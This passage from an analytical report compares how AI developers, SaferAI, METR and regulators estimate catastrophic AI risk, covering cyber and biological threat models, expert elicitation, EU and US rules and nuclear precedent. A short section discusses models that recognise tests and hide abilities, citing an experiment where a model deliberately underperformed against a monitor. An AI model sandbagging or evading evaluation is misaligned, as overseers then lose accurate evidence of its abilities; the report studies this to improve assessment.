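Another weakness is that the model treats its factors as independent. More gangs would presumably attack if more attacks succeeded, but the model doesn't link the two. With lognormal factors, a correlation of 0.5 between the number of gangs and the chance of success would raise the mean loss in the ransomware scenario by more than half and the 95th percentile from $1.75 billion to about $2.7 billion. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, the team says it could add such links using copulas, functions that tie separate distributions together. Experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and the team isn't sure that poor estimates would be better than leaving the links out.

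The benchmarks cover only part of an attack. For example, SaferAI found no good test of ransom negotiation, so it linked that step to Cybench, partly because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles. The human experts disagreed more about this step than about most others. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that one can learn much from benchmark scores about the impact of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. The team agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the risk model's main limitation, and said it was adding evidence from more realistic tests, records of AI behaviour and incident databases.

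The same critic would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, because they could then allow for effects that the multiplication ignores, such as gangs attacking more when crime pays and companies spending more on defence as losses mount. The team answered that narrow questions are easier to answer, that older research on elicitation favours them, and that a single total would not show which factor is responsible. It also found that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic considered this last reason a bad one, because experts who agree on every part but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and SaferAI's formula hides that disagreement. The team conceded that the biggest drawback of its models is probably that they are static. It hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to check the detailed model. This seems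 the right test, because a large gap would mean that one of them is missing something important.

The model also leaves some things out. It covers nine scenarios, so adding them up does not give the total risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and it cannot represent kinds of attack that do not yet exist. Murray and colleagues think it probably underestimates losses where a few rare disasters cause most of the damage. Other omissions raise its estimates, because attackers in the model have full access to the AI without developers' safeguards, and defenders do not improve their security in response. It is hard to say whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk overall.

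### Checks against evidence

SaferAI tested its review process by giving an expert a scenario with three of its twelve baseline probabilities falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but SaferAI had warned the expert that some values might be false, and two of the objections were gentle. SaferAI had raised one chance of success from 50% to 85%, which the expert called "probably a little high", suggesting 60% instead. Reviewers might therefore miss smaller errors, even when they are looking for them.

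Recorded ransom payments also provide a rough check on the baseline. Its 10 ransomware gangs would together collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. They have about 100 members in total, and Murray and colleagues estimate that roughly 3,000 people are in the same business. If all 3,000 earned at the same rate, ransoms would total $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The two totals are of the same order of magnitude, but the comparison tests only the ransoms, which are about a fifth of the baseline losses, and not the effect of AI.

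That effect is harder to check. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials in which people attempt cyber tasks with and without AI, then compare them with the results. They also expect that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, ransomware attacks per gang will rise enough for security companies to notice. But AI models and criminals' habits will be changing at the same time, so it will be hard to attribute a rise to AI.

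The team defends publishing uncertain numbers by pointing to nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. The estimate drew intense criticism, and the commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the analysts had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from such events.

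Ransomware might provide a similar test sooner, because payments leave records. At the 95th percentile for current AI, ransoms in the small-business scenario alone would total $374 million a year, almost half of what Chainalysis counted worldwide for 2024. A rise of that size should be visible in the payment data for 2026. But total payments fell by 36% in 2024, so a single year's change would be weak evidence about AI. If no such rise appears, SaferAI would have reason to lower the top of its range.

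## How the assessments compare, and what the rules ask for

The table compares nine cases using Paté-Cornell's levels: 0 (a named hazard), 2 (a plausible upper bound), 3 (a best estimate, sometimes only in words) and 4 (a probability distribution). The last column gives the decision rule.

| Case | Measurement | Inference | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra in biology | Level 3: single scores, with intervals for one test of safeguards | Level 2 for "High"; level 3 in words for "not Critical" | Level 0: threats named | Safeguards unless OpenAI can rule out the capability |
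| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Level 3: scores after training for harm | Level 2: below o3 even after retraining | No level: a comparison with existing models | Release, informed by the bound |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Level 3: results against an alert threshold | Level 2 in intent before an alert; level 3 in words after it | Level 3 in words: "acceptable" | Safeguards and judgement above the critical level |
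| xAI, 2025 | Level 3: one rate per test | Level 3 in words | Level 3 in words: "acceptable" | Both rates under fixed limits |
| Anthropic, biological weapons | Level 3 with error margins | Level 2: threshold not ruled out | Level 3 in words, plus ranges for novel weapons | Safeguards unless Anthropic can rule out the capability |
| Anthropic, misalignment | Level 3: catch rates for monitors | Level 3 in words | Level 3 in words, with a margin of unknown size | Overall judgement |
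| Anthropic, automated research | Level 3 with a sensitivity analysis | Level 3: "not yet by a factor of 2" | Level 3 in words: "low" | Early warning at a doubling |
| METR, acceleration at Anthropic | A 95% confidence interval and a sensitivity analysis | Level 3 with an informal range | Level 3 in words: "low" | None, as an outside assessor |
| SaferAI, cyberattacks | Level 3: benchmark result treated as exact | Level 4 | Level 4 for frequent crimes, incomplete for rare attacks | None yet |

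### Numbers for the test, words for the risk

All nine assessments start from scores or rates, but only two reach a numerical estimate of harm. Error bars are much less common than numbers, even for measurements. Anthropic gave error bars for its trial of written weapons plans, and METR gave them for its estimate of the acceleration, but OpenAI gave them for only some tests. The assessments therefore usually report test results as numbers without error bars and describe the risk in words, though SaferAI does the reverse.

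Assessors also tend to give margins of error where the uncertainty is smallest. The top of METR's confidence interval is less than twice the bottom. The two published ranges for harm are far wider. Anthropic's range for novel weapons spans a factor of 400, and SaferAI's range for ransomware against small businesses spans a factor of about 200. A reader who sees error bars on a test result but only a one-word rating for the risk could easily conclude that the test result is the more uncertain of the two.

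No developer in the table has published a probability that its own models will contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's range for novel weapons comes closest, but it covers the whole threat, not only the risk added by the company's models. GovAI's estimate for epidemics caused by lone attackers shows that an outside group can calculate added risk, though the estimate depends on an assumed uplift.

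### Why the ratings are hard to compare

OpenAI classes Astra as "High" in biology, which describes the model's ability before safeguards. Anthropic rates its own model's risk from known biological weapons as "low", which describes harm after safeguards. The same model could receive both labels, so they don't show that OpenAI's model is more dangerous.

The assessors also use different baselines. For "High" in biology, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, but for gpt-oss it was existing models. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers also use human performance and their own previous models as baselines. It warns that when baselines shift, total risk across the industry can rise without anyone detecting it.

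Suppose the yearly probability of some attack is 1% without generative AI, 1.8% with the models now available and 2% after a new release. A developer could honestly report the 0.2 percentage points added by the new model, the one point added by generative AI as a whole, or the 2% total. The smallest of these figures is a tenth of the largest.

Comparing a model with existing ones has an advantage, though, because uncertainties that affect both sides cancel out. The number of attackers might be anywhere from a third of the analyst's estimate to three times it, so the 2% could be anything from about 0.7% to 6%, but the new release would still raise the risk by about a ninth. OpenAI could therefore judge what gpt-oss added without knowing how many attackers there are.

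The assessments also differ in scope. A system card covers one model, Anthropic's risk report covers the whole company, and SaferAI's risk model covers attackers worldwide. Moving from one model or threat to a whole company requires adding risks together, which is difficult when they are described in words. Four separate risks of 1 in 1,000 a year add up to about 1 in 250, and five companies with that total add up to about 1 in 50. If each of the four risks is instead rated "low", nobody can tell from those ratings whether the total is low too. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, and often have no method for judging the total or don't state it.

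### What the EU Code requires

The most detailed rules on estimating these risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, and this chapter covers the most advanced models. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

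Under Measure 3.3, a developer that signs the Code must set out how each "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, could lead to harm, using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". Under Measure 3.4, it must then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate can be a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another "adequate" format, and it "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative".

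A qualitative estimate is therefore enough, at least in format. The text gives three examples: a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and a matrix with ranges for the percentage and for the damage in euros. Anthropic's "low" would fit the first. But a one-word score is hard to reconcile with the duty to estimate both probability and severity, because it merges the two, and a "moderate" risk could be either a likely small harm or an unlikely disaster.

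The rules set a higher standard for the estimation method than for the format of the result. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, and the glossary defines state of the art as going "beyond best practice". Since SaferAI has produced distributions for cyberattacks, a regulator could argue that a one-word estimate based on informal discussion no longer meets this standard. The developer would reply that the rules explicitly permit qualitative estimates. The text does not specify how advanced a method must be when its result is a single word, but the standard can rise as methods improve, without redrafting.

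The drafters dealt with uncertainty more directly in Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must include a safety margin that takes into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

- The sources of risk, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment itself, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and the past accuracy of similar assessments.
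- The safeguards, which people might get around, switch off or subvert.

Google DeepMind's buffer is a margin of this kind, and Anthropic's missing classifiers show why safeguards need one too. But the measure only requires the margin to be "appropriate" and sets no minimum size or level of confidence. Developers must define the tiers it applies to by what models can do, and they may also use risk estimates. A developer can therefore satisfy much of the measure at the inference layer, by leaving room below a capability threshold.

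The Code is more specific about uncertainty over dates. In their frameworks, developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and developers must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. It is odd that the Code suggests a range or a distribution for these dates but accepts one word for the harm such a model might do. The signatories' taskforce has discussed combining companies' forecasts into an industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

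Statistical standards appear mainly in the glossary's account of sound model evaluations. Developers can show that a test is sound by using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting a real effect). Measure 3.4 lists no similar standards for estimates of harm, so a developer could follow the chapter closely and publish careful statistics for its tests, but still describe the risk with a single word.

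Before releasing a model, signatories must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The report must explain "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" and give details of the safety margins. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, which is close to a qualitative sensitivity analysis.

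### California and New York

The American state laws require disclosure and leave the method of estimation to developers. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally.

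New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same on these points. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

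Neither state requires a probability or mentions uncertainty in its requirements for frameworks and risk summaries. Both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident that passes a stated number of casualties or amount of damage, but neither says how probable a risk must be to count as "material". The definition also leaves out most of what SaferAI estimates, because thousands of separate ransomware attacks are not a single incident, whatever their total cost.

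Both states prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A court could compare a published probability of 1 in 10,000 with a company's internal estimates more easily than it could test the word "low". This could lead a company's lawyers to prefer publishing the word instead of a number, although the exception should protect an honest estimate with a wide range.

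### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Another criticism, besides the missing numbers, is that developers treat what they have measured as if it were the truth. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 paper on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of highly advanced AI, published the paper, but the three wrote in their own names. Where Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose" severe risks, for example, they insert "we assess to" before "pose", because a test can miss a dangerous ability. They say that none of the five companies adequately allows for such misses.

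They would have developers estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance of failing to detect it, the chance that safeguards are inadequate, and the risk that remains. An invented example shows why the chances matter together. If a developer has a 10% chance of failing to anticipate a capability, a 10% chance of missing it in tests and a 20% chance of having inadequate safeguards, the chance of at least one failure is

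1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 35%

if each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A framework that describes the three steps without probabilities can make each look reliable and give no hint of the total.

Collman and colleagues also object to leaving out poorly understood threats. Anthropic had said that highly persuasive AI was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". They reply that Anthropic could justify the omission by arguing that the risk is below some percentage, but not by citing a lack of understanding. This seems right, because leaving out a threat affects a decision in the same way as setting its risk to zero, and a lack of understanding is a poor reason to do that.

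Some of the criticism is out of date. It covers five frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and at least four of them have since changed. OpenAI now describes a round of testing as a lower bound on ability, Anthropic's formula includes undiscovered misalignment, and xAI has committed to estimating the probability of harm. But the central complaint still applies to the cases in the table, because none of these developers states how likely its tests are to miss a dangerous model or how much risk it will accept overall.

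Collman and colleagues also give their own estimate in words, calling the likelihood of an extinction-level disaster "very high". They suspect that developers avoid numbers because an honest calculation would show that continuing is reckless. But METR also uses words, even though it isn't under the same commercial pressure, so the absence of numbers is weak evidence about what a developer privately believes.

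### Which gaps developers could close now

Ziosi and colleagues sort each problem by type, which makes it easier to separate reluctance from difficulty. Some problems arise because experts lack consensus, some because AI does not fit established risk management, and some because developers have not applied what is already known. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote the review, so it is not wholly independent of SaferAI's argument for fuller estimates.

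| Gap | How Ziosi and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|
| Developers apply acceptance criteria inconsistently | Poor implementation |
| Developers use different baselines, which can hide a growing total | Poor implementation |
| Capability thresholds have no clear link to harm | Poor fit with established methods |
| No agreed way to present estimates that are usable and show uncertainty | Poor fit with established methods |
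| No settled way to judge the total of very different risks | Poor fit with established methods |
| Risk models may miss links between causes, and data are scarce | Lack of consensus |

This supports part of MIRI's case. Developers could agree on baselines now and state a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say their thresholds often lack. But no existing method would give a reliable figure for the risk of loss of control, for which there are no relevant historical data. An estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards would also depend heavily on evidence that the safeguards work, which is thin because many of them are new.

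Ziosi and colleagues also warn of false precision, particularly when numerical scores are used to compare different kinds of risk. This counts against a single figure such as "0.3% a year", but much less against a range. Verbal ratings can hide uncertainty just as well. Readers learned how much Anthropic's "low" rating for novel weapons covered only because the company also gave numbers.

### The developers' reasons

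The reason developers state most directly is that they do not know enough, as Anthropic said about misalignment and xAI said about loss of control. That would justify giving a very wide numerical range as much as it justifies using a word. Anthropic's staff must have had some idea of the size of the risk to choose between "very low" and "low".

The other stated reason is secrecy. OpenAI cites the risk of helping attackers, and Anthropic cites the risk of helping competitors. Secrecy better justifies withholding the evidence behind an estimate than the estimate itself, although outsiders can't easily check a probability without its evidence. It is also a weak reason for not making an estimate at all, because companies can share one in confidence. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives each full report, redacted only where national security laws require it, while the public may see only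 a summary. The AI Office may therefore already have fuller estimates than any in the table.

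## What moving to higher levels would require

A developer that rates a risk "low" could replace the word with a number fairly quickly, because its staff would only have to agree on roughly what "low" means. A probability distribution takes much more work, because the developer needs a model of how the harm would occur, estimates for each part of that model, and some evidence that the people supplying the estimates are good at making them.

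### From words to numbers

The first requirement is a published scale. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, provides one. Probabilistic risk assessment is the method nuclear engineers use to trace sequences of failures and estimate how likely each one is. The AI version has nine likelihood levels, from between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and six severity levels, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. The likelihood levels differ by orders of magnitude, so two assessors who estimate 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 8,000 can still choose the same level.

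A probability also needs a named harm, a period and a population. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI study, gives a baseline of 0.15% a year for epidemics that an individual or a group of up to five people starts deliberately and that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute produced a median of 0.3% for 2028, but it counted any human-caused outbreak, including a laboratory accident, that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. These events differ too much for the ratio between the two figures to mean much. The period matters just as much, since 0.3% a year is about 3% over a decade.

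A complete statement might be: "We estimate a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses our models to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people worldwide during 2027." This is hardly longer than the verbal ratings in Anthropic's risk reports, and a critic could say exactly what they disagree with.

### From numbers to ranges

Evaluators can get a range for a test result by repeating the measurement. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of variability. A legal rule of thumb treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the paper's example, a tool with an average ratio of 85% appears to pass, but greater variation around the same average raises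 the probability of an unfair outcome by more than 60%.

Repetition does not reduce epistemic uncertainty, so assessors have to state ranges based on judgement. Wilson and colleagues suggest interval probabilities. An assessor might put the chance that a model produces false information between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. The assessor then considers the event at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss. The assessor would also rate the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. An assessor who used sound methods may still give a rating of weak because little evidence is available.

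People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. For their cyber model, Murray and colleagues used IDEA, a four-step questioning procedure designed to reduce this overconfidence. Checking whether such a procedure has worked requires measuring calibration by comparing the answers with what happened.

### From ranges to distributions

A distribution requires a causal model, which divides the harm into factors that people can estimate separately. GovAI's model has six: the number of people with each level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI study, estimated these from past cases, interviews, comparable events in other fields and a forecasting survey, then combined them in a Monte Carlo simulation.

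If AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan attacks, the number of people able to make a virus without being stopped rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is partly because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to try. The 90% range for the annual probability is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Eleven reviewers who supplied their own figures arrived at similar but somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

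Uncertainty about the number of would-be attackers affects both ranges, so their overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. To find the range for the increase itself, the simulation has to use the same number of attackers for both cases in each draw.

Touzet and colleagues say that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence of this sort. Wisakanto and colleagues deal with part of the problem by asking about each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

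P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

This allows for one step making the next more likely, but not for an assessor who is too optimistic about every step. Such shared errors widen the range for the product of the estimates, as they would for Anthropic's three estimates for novel weapons.

### Checking the forecasters

Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was a partial test of people who forecast biological risk. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of novices would complete the trial's three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The group included 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity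 experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the result. The groups were small and the differences between them were noisy, but a developer that consulted only specialists would still be taking a risk.

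The test was less informative about epidemics. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18% for a major outbreak in 2028, close to the full group's 0.3%. Three months later, of the 65 forecasters who had learned the results, 26 had lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 had kept it and 9 had raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. People who are good at predicting a laboratory trial may not be good at predicting what terrorists will do.

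The survey linked a test result to the size of a risk, which developers' documents do not do. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it. The median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore only about doubled the forecast risk, presumably because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

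### The 2025 study of biological risk

The best-known elicitation on AI and biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published in July 2025. The panel consisted of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first unconditionally and then on various assumptions about AI and safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the main results:

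| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies against jailbreaks and a law requiring firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Based on these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

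Most of the participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This undermines the 0.3% baseline. A consistent forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can give it at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Now that AI has passed, the panel's own figures suggest an estimate nearer 1.5%, before any allowance for safeguards.

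However, the 77 people in the later survey also gave a median of 0.3%, even though o3 had already passed the test. They were a different panel and answered a slightly different question, which may explain this result. Forecasters may also change their minds less than they say they will. If so, conditional forecasts exaggerate how much people believe a capability matters.

### What pooling hides

The institute's chart of the 2025 results shows the median and its 95% confidence interval. That interval indicates how much the median might change with another panel of the same kind, and it narrows as the panel grows, however much the members disagree. Forecasters in the later survey disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a major outbreak a probability of 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave it 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

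When forecasters disagree this much, the pooled estimate depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose five people give 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, the average is 1.3%, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.09%. The average is right for calculating expected deaths if all five are equally credible, but one careless answer can dominate it. The median resists careless answers, but it would stay at 0.3% even if the last person said 50% instead of 5%.

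The choice of panel can also affect the estimates. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, in which the superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of biological risk. In the 2025 study, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers.

In Paté-Cornell's terms, each forecaster supplied one point on a risk curve, the probability of more than 100,000 deaths. Together, the answers give one point from each curve in a family, which is close to level 5. Publishing only the median reduces them to a single best estimate, which is level 3. Developers that consult experts could avoid this loss with almost no extra work by publishing every answer anonymously, along with the reasons for the highest and lowest.

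### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Both forecasting studies concern one kind of harm, whereas the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues is meant to cover everything an AI system might do. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level with the others fixed, and write scenarios that lead from there to harm. They consider what could go wrong if the system is very good at something and if it is unexpectedly bad at something.

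Assessors then choose a severity level and a likelihood level for each scenario and record their evidence. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that rate is partial evidence for one step of a scenario. A fixed table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The resulting report card presents risk in bands. It shows the highest risk level for each group of items, the highest level overall, and a chart of six kinds of systemic harm, such as infrastructure failure. A separate grid shows how many scenarios fall at each combination of severity and likelihood. Adding up the probabilities of all scenarios at or above each severity would turn that grid into a rough risk curve, if the scenarios don't overlap.

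The headline figure contains less information than the estimates behind it. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the highest estimate stands, and the card reports the highest scenario. This is level 2 caution, even though the inputs are probabilities. The headline also doesn't show how risk adds up across scenarios, since ten separate scenarios at the same level produce the same figure as one.

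Wisakanto and colleagues accept imprecision in exchange for breadth, because they would rather have rough answers about many threats than an excellent answer about the wrong one. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists subjective probabilities, high cost and the danger that examples will limit assessors' imagination among the project's weaknesses. The framework's spreadsheet was still an alpha version in initial user testing when the paper appeared. The paper acknowledges that the framework's results may not be perfectly reproducible, and a trial could measure how far two teams would differ on the same model.

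### Rare events give little data

Experts on cyberattacks can consult databases of software flaws and reports of past breaches, while experts on biological attacks have only a few very different cases to draw on. Elicitation can refine the biological experts' estimates, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that no one can validate those estimates against attacks that never happened.

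Waiting for data would not help much. If one expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another put it at 1.5%, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the first expert by ten to one.

Assessors can still test parts of a risk when they can't test the whole. They can count how often novices succeed in laboratory trials and how often attempts to order suspicious DNA from suppliers succeed. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about intent. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make such a virus in a given year. With about 150,000 such people in the world, that is one attempt every 22 years, which is too rare to measure. A distribution can include this uncertainty, but it will stay wide however many trials developers run.

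The biological work also remains scattered. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that no published elicitation yet covers every stage of the chain from attacker to harm against an explicit baseline and with validation across companies.

### Nobody can list every scenario

Adding up the probabilities of listed scenarios gives the total risk only if the list is complete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such list can be complete for frontier AI, because many of the possible harms have never happened and no one has thought of them. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but does know what liver damage is. AI analysts may not know what the harm is, let alone how likely it is.

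As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed accounts of catastrophes and that separate underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results and the process would start again, with each round identifying some events that no one had imagined before. The precedent is an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, in which insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to stay independent. They expect the process to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because an underwriter can assign a low probability to an implausible story.

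The insurers' scenario specified the street corner, the hour and the wind. Each added detail makes the loss easier to estimate, but it also makes the exact event less likely. Underwriters therefore have to put a probability on the whole class of events that the scenario represents, and someone has to decide which events belong to that class.

The process could also give a rough estimate of the risk from scenarios that nobody has listed. Suppose the first round of scenarios adds up to a risk of 1% a year, the second adds 0.4% and the third adds 0.16%. If each later round adds 40% as much as the one before, the unlisted scenarios come to about 0.11% a year, which an assessor could report as a separate line. That estimate would be too low if all the writers missed the same scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues do not claim to eliminate the problem, but reporting an estimate for unlisted scenarios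 is better than leaving them out, which implies that they carry no risk.

### Many tests can fail for one reason

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so several tests can miss a dangerous ability for the same reason. As with Anthropic's claims about misalignment, more evidence of the same kind adds little if a single deception could explain all of it. If five tests each have an independent 10% chance of missing the ability, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 2% chance that the model hides the ability from all five, the chance that they all miss it rises to just over 2%.

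Two backup pumps are little better than one if the same flood can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. They usually include the flood in the risk model as an event with its own probability, and put the second pump on higher ground. An AI assessor could likewise estimate the probability that a model hides its abilities, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests, such as records of real use or studies of its internal workings.

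OpenAI's experiment in which GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed measured how often a monitor would detect the underperformance. It did not measure how often a model would underperform unprompted, which is harder to estimate. For now, any range for that rate would have to be wide.

### The precedent of nuclear power

Nuclear engineers also began with almost no accidents to learn from. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, traced how failures of individual parts could combine into a disaster. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with upper and lower bounds. SaferAI's team cites this estimate in defence of publishing uncertain numbers.

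In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The commission took until 1990 to complete NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that drew on expert panels and published full distributions for the frequency and consequences of severe accidents.

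Much of the work in between concerned the problems that AI assessors now face. Analysts had to collect failure records for equipment, account for operators' mistakes, and model fires and earthquakes that could disable several safety systems at once. They also had to develop formal ways of questioning experts about matters that experiments could not settle, such as how a molten core would behave.

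Core melts are too rare for engineers to check their estimated frequency by observation. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one every 200 years. But engineers can calculate the frequency from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to measure, because they know how the parts fit together. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and that the model may itself create ways of failing that its developer did not foresee. Reactors also keep much the same design for decades, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's successor within three months.

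AI assessors have some advantages over Rasmussen's team. They can run the same model thousands of times at little cost, whereas the team could not test reactor core meltdowns repeatedly. They can also use methods the team had to develop as it went, and they know from earlier work that first estimates of uncertainty tend to be too narrow.

A more basic difference is that AI developers can't yet back their probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events, because they don't understand their models' internal workings well enough. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them use both. A nuclear reactor, for example, has a containment building whose strength engineers can calculate, so public safety doesn't depend only on the estimated chance of a core meltdown.

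## Whether fuller treatment of uncertainty would change decisions

Estimating a distribution for harm takes experts, money and months of work, so a developer can reasonably ask whether the result would change its decisions. Decision theory gives a good reason to think it often would not. A developer minimizing expected loss compares options only by their average loss, so the rest of the distribution doesn't affect its choice.

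### When the average is enough

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 and causes a certain loss of 0.68, so that releasing it is worth 0.32. A second model brings the same benefit, but its loss is 0.2 with a probability of 90% and 5 with a probability of 10%. Its expected loss is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68

so releasing it is also worth 0.32. Only the second model could cause a disaster, yet a developer that minimises expected loss should treat the two alike and release both.

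This argument has four premises:

- The decision-maker minimises expected loss.
- The unit of loss is one in which twice as much is twice as bad.
- The figure in hand is the average, not some other central estimate.
- The decision-maker has to choose now and cannot learn more first.

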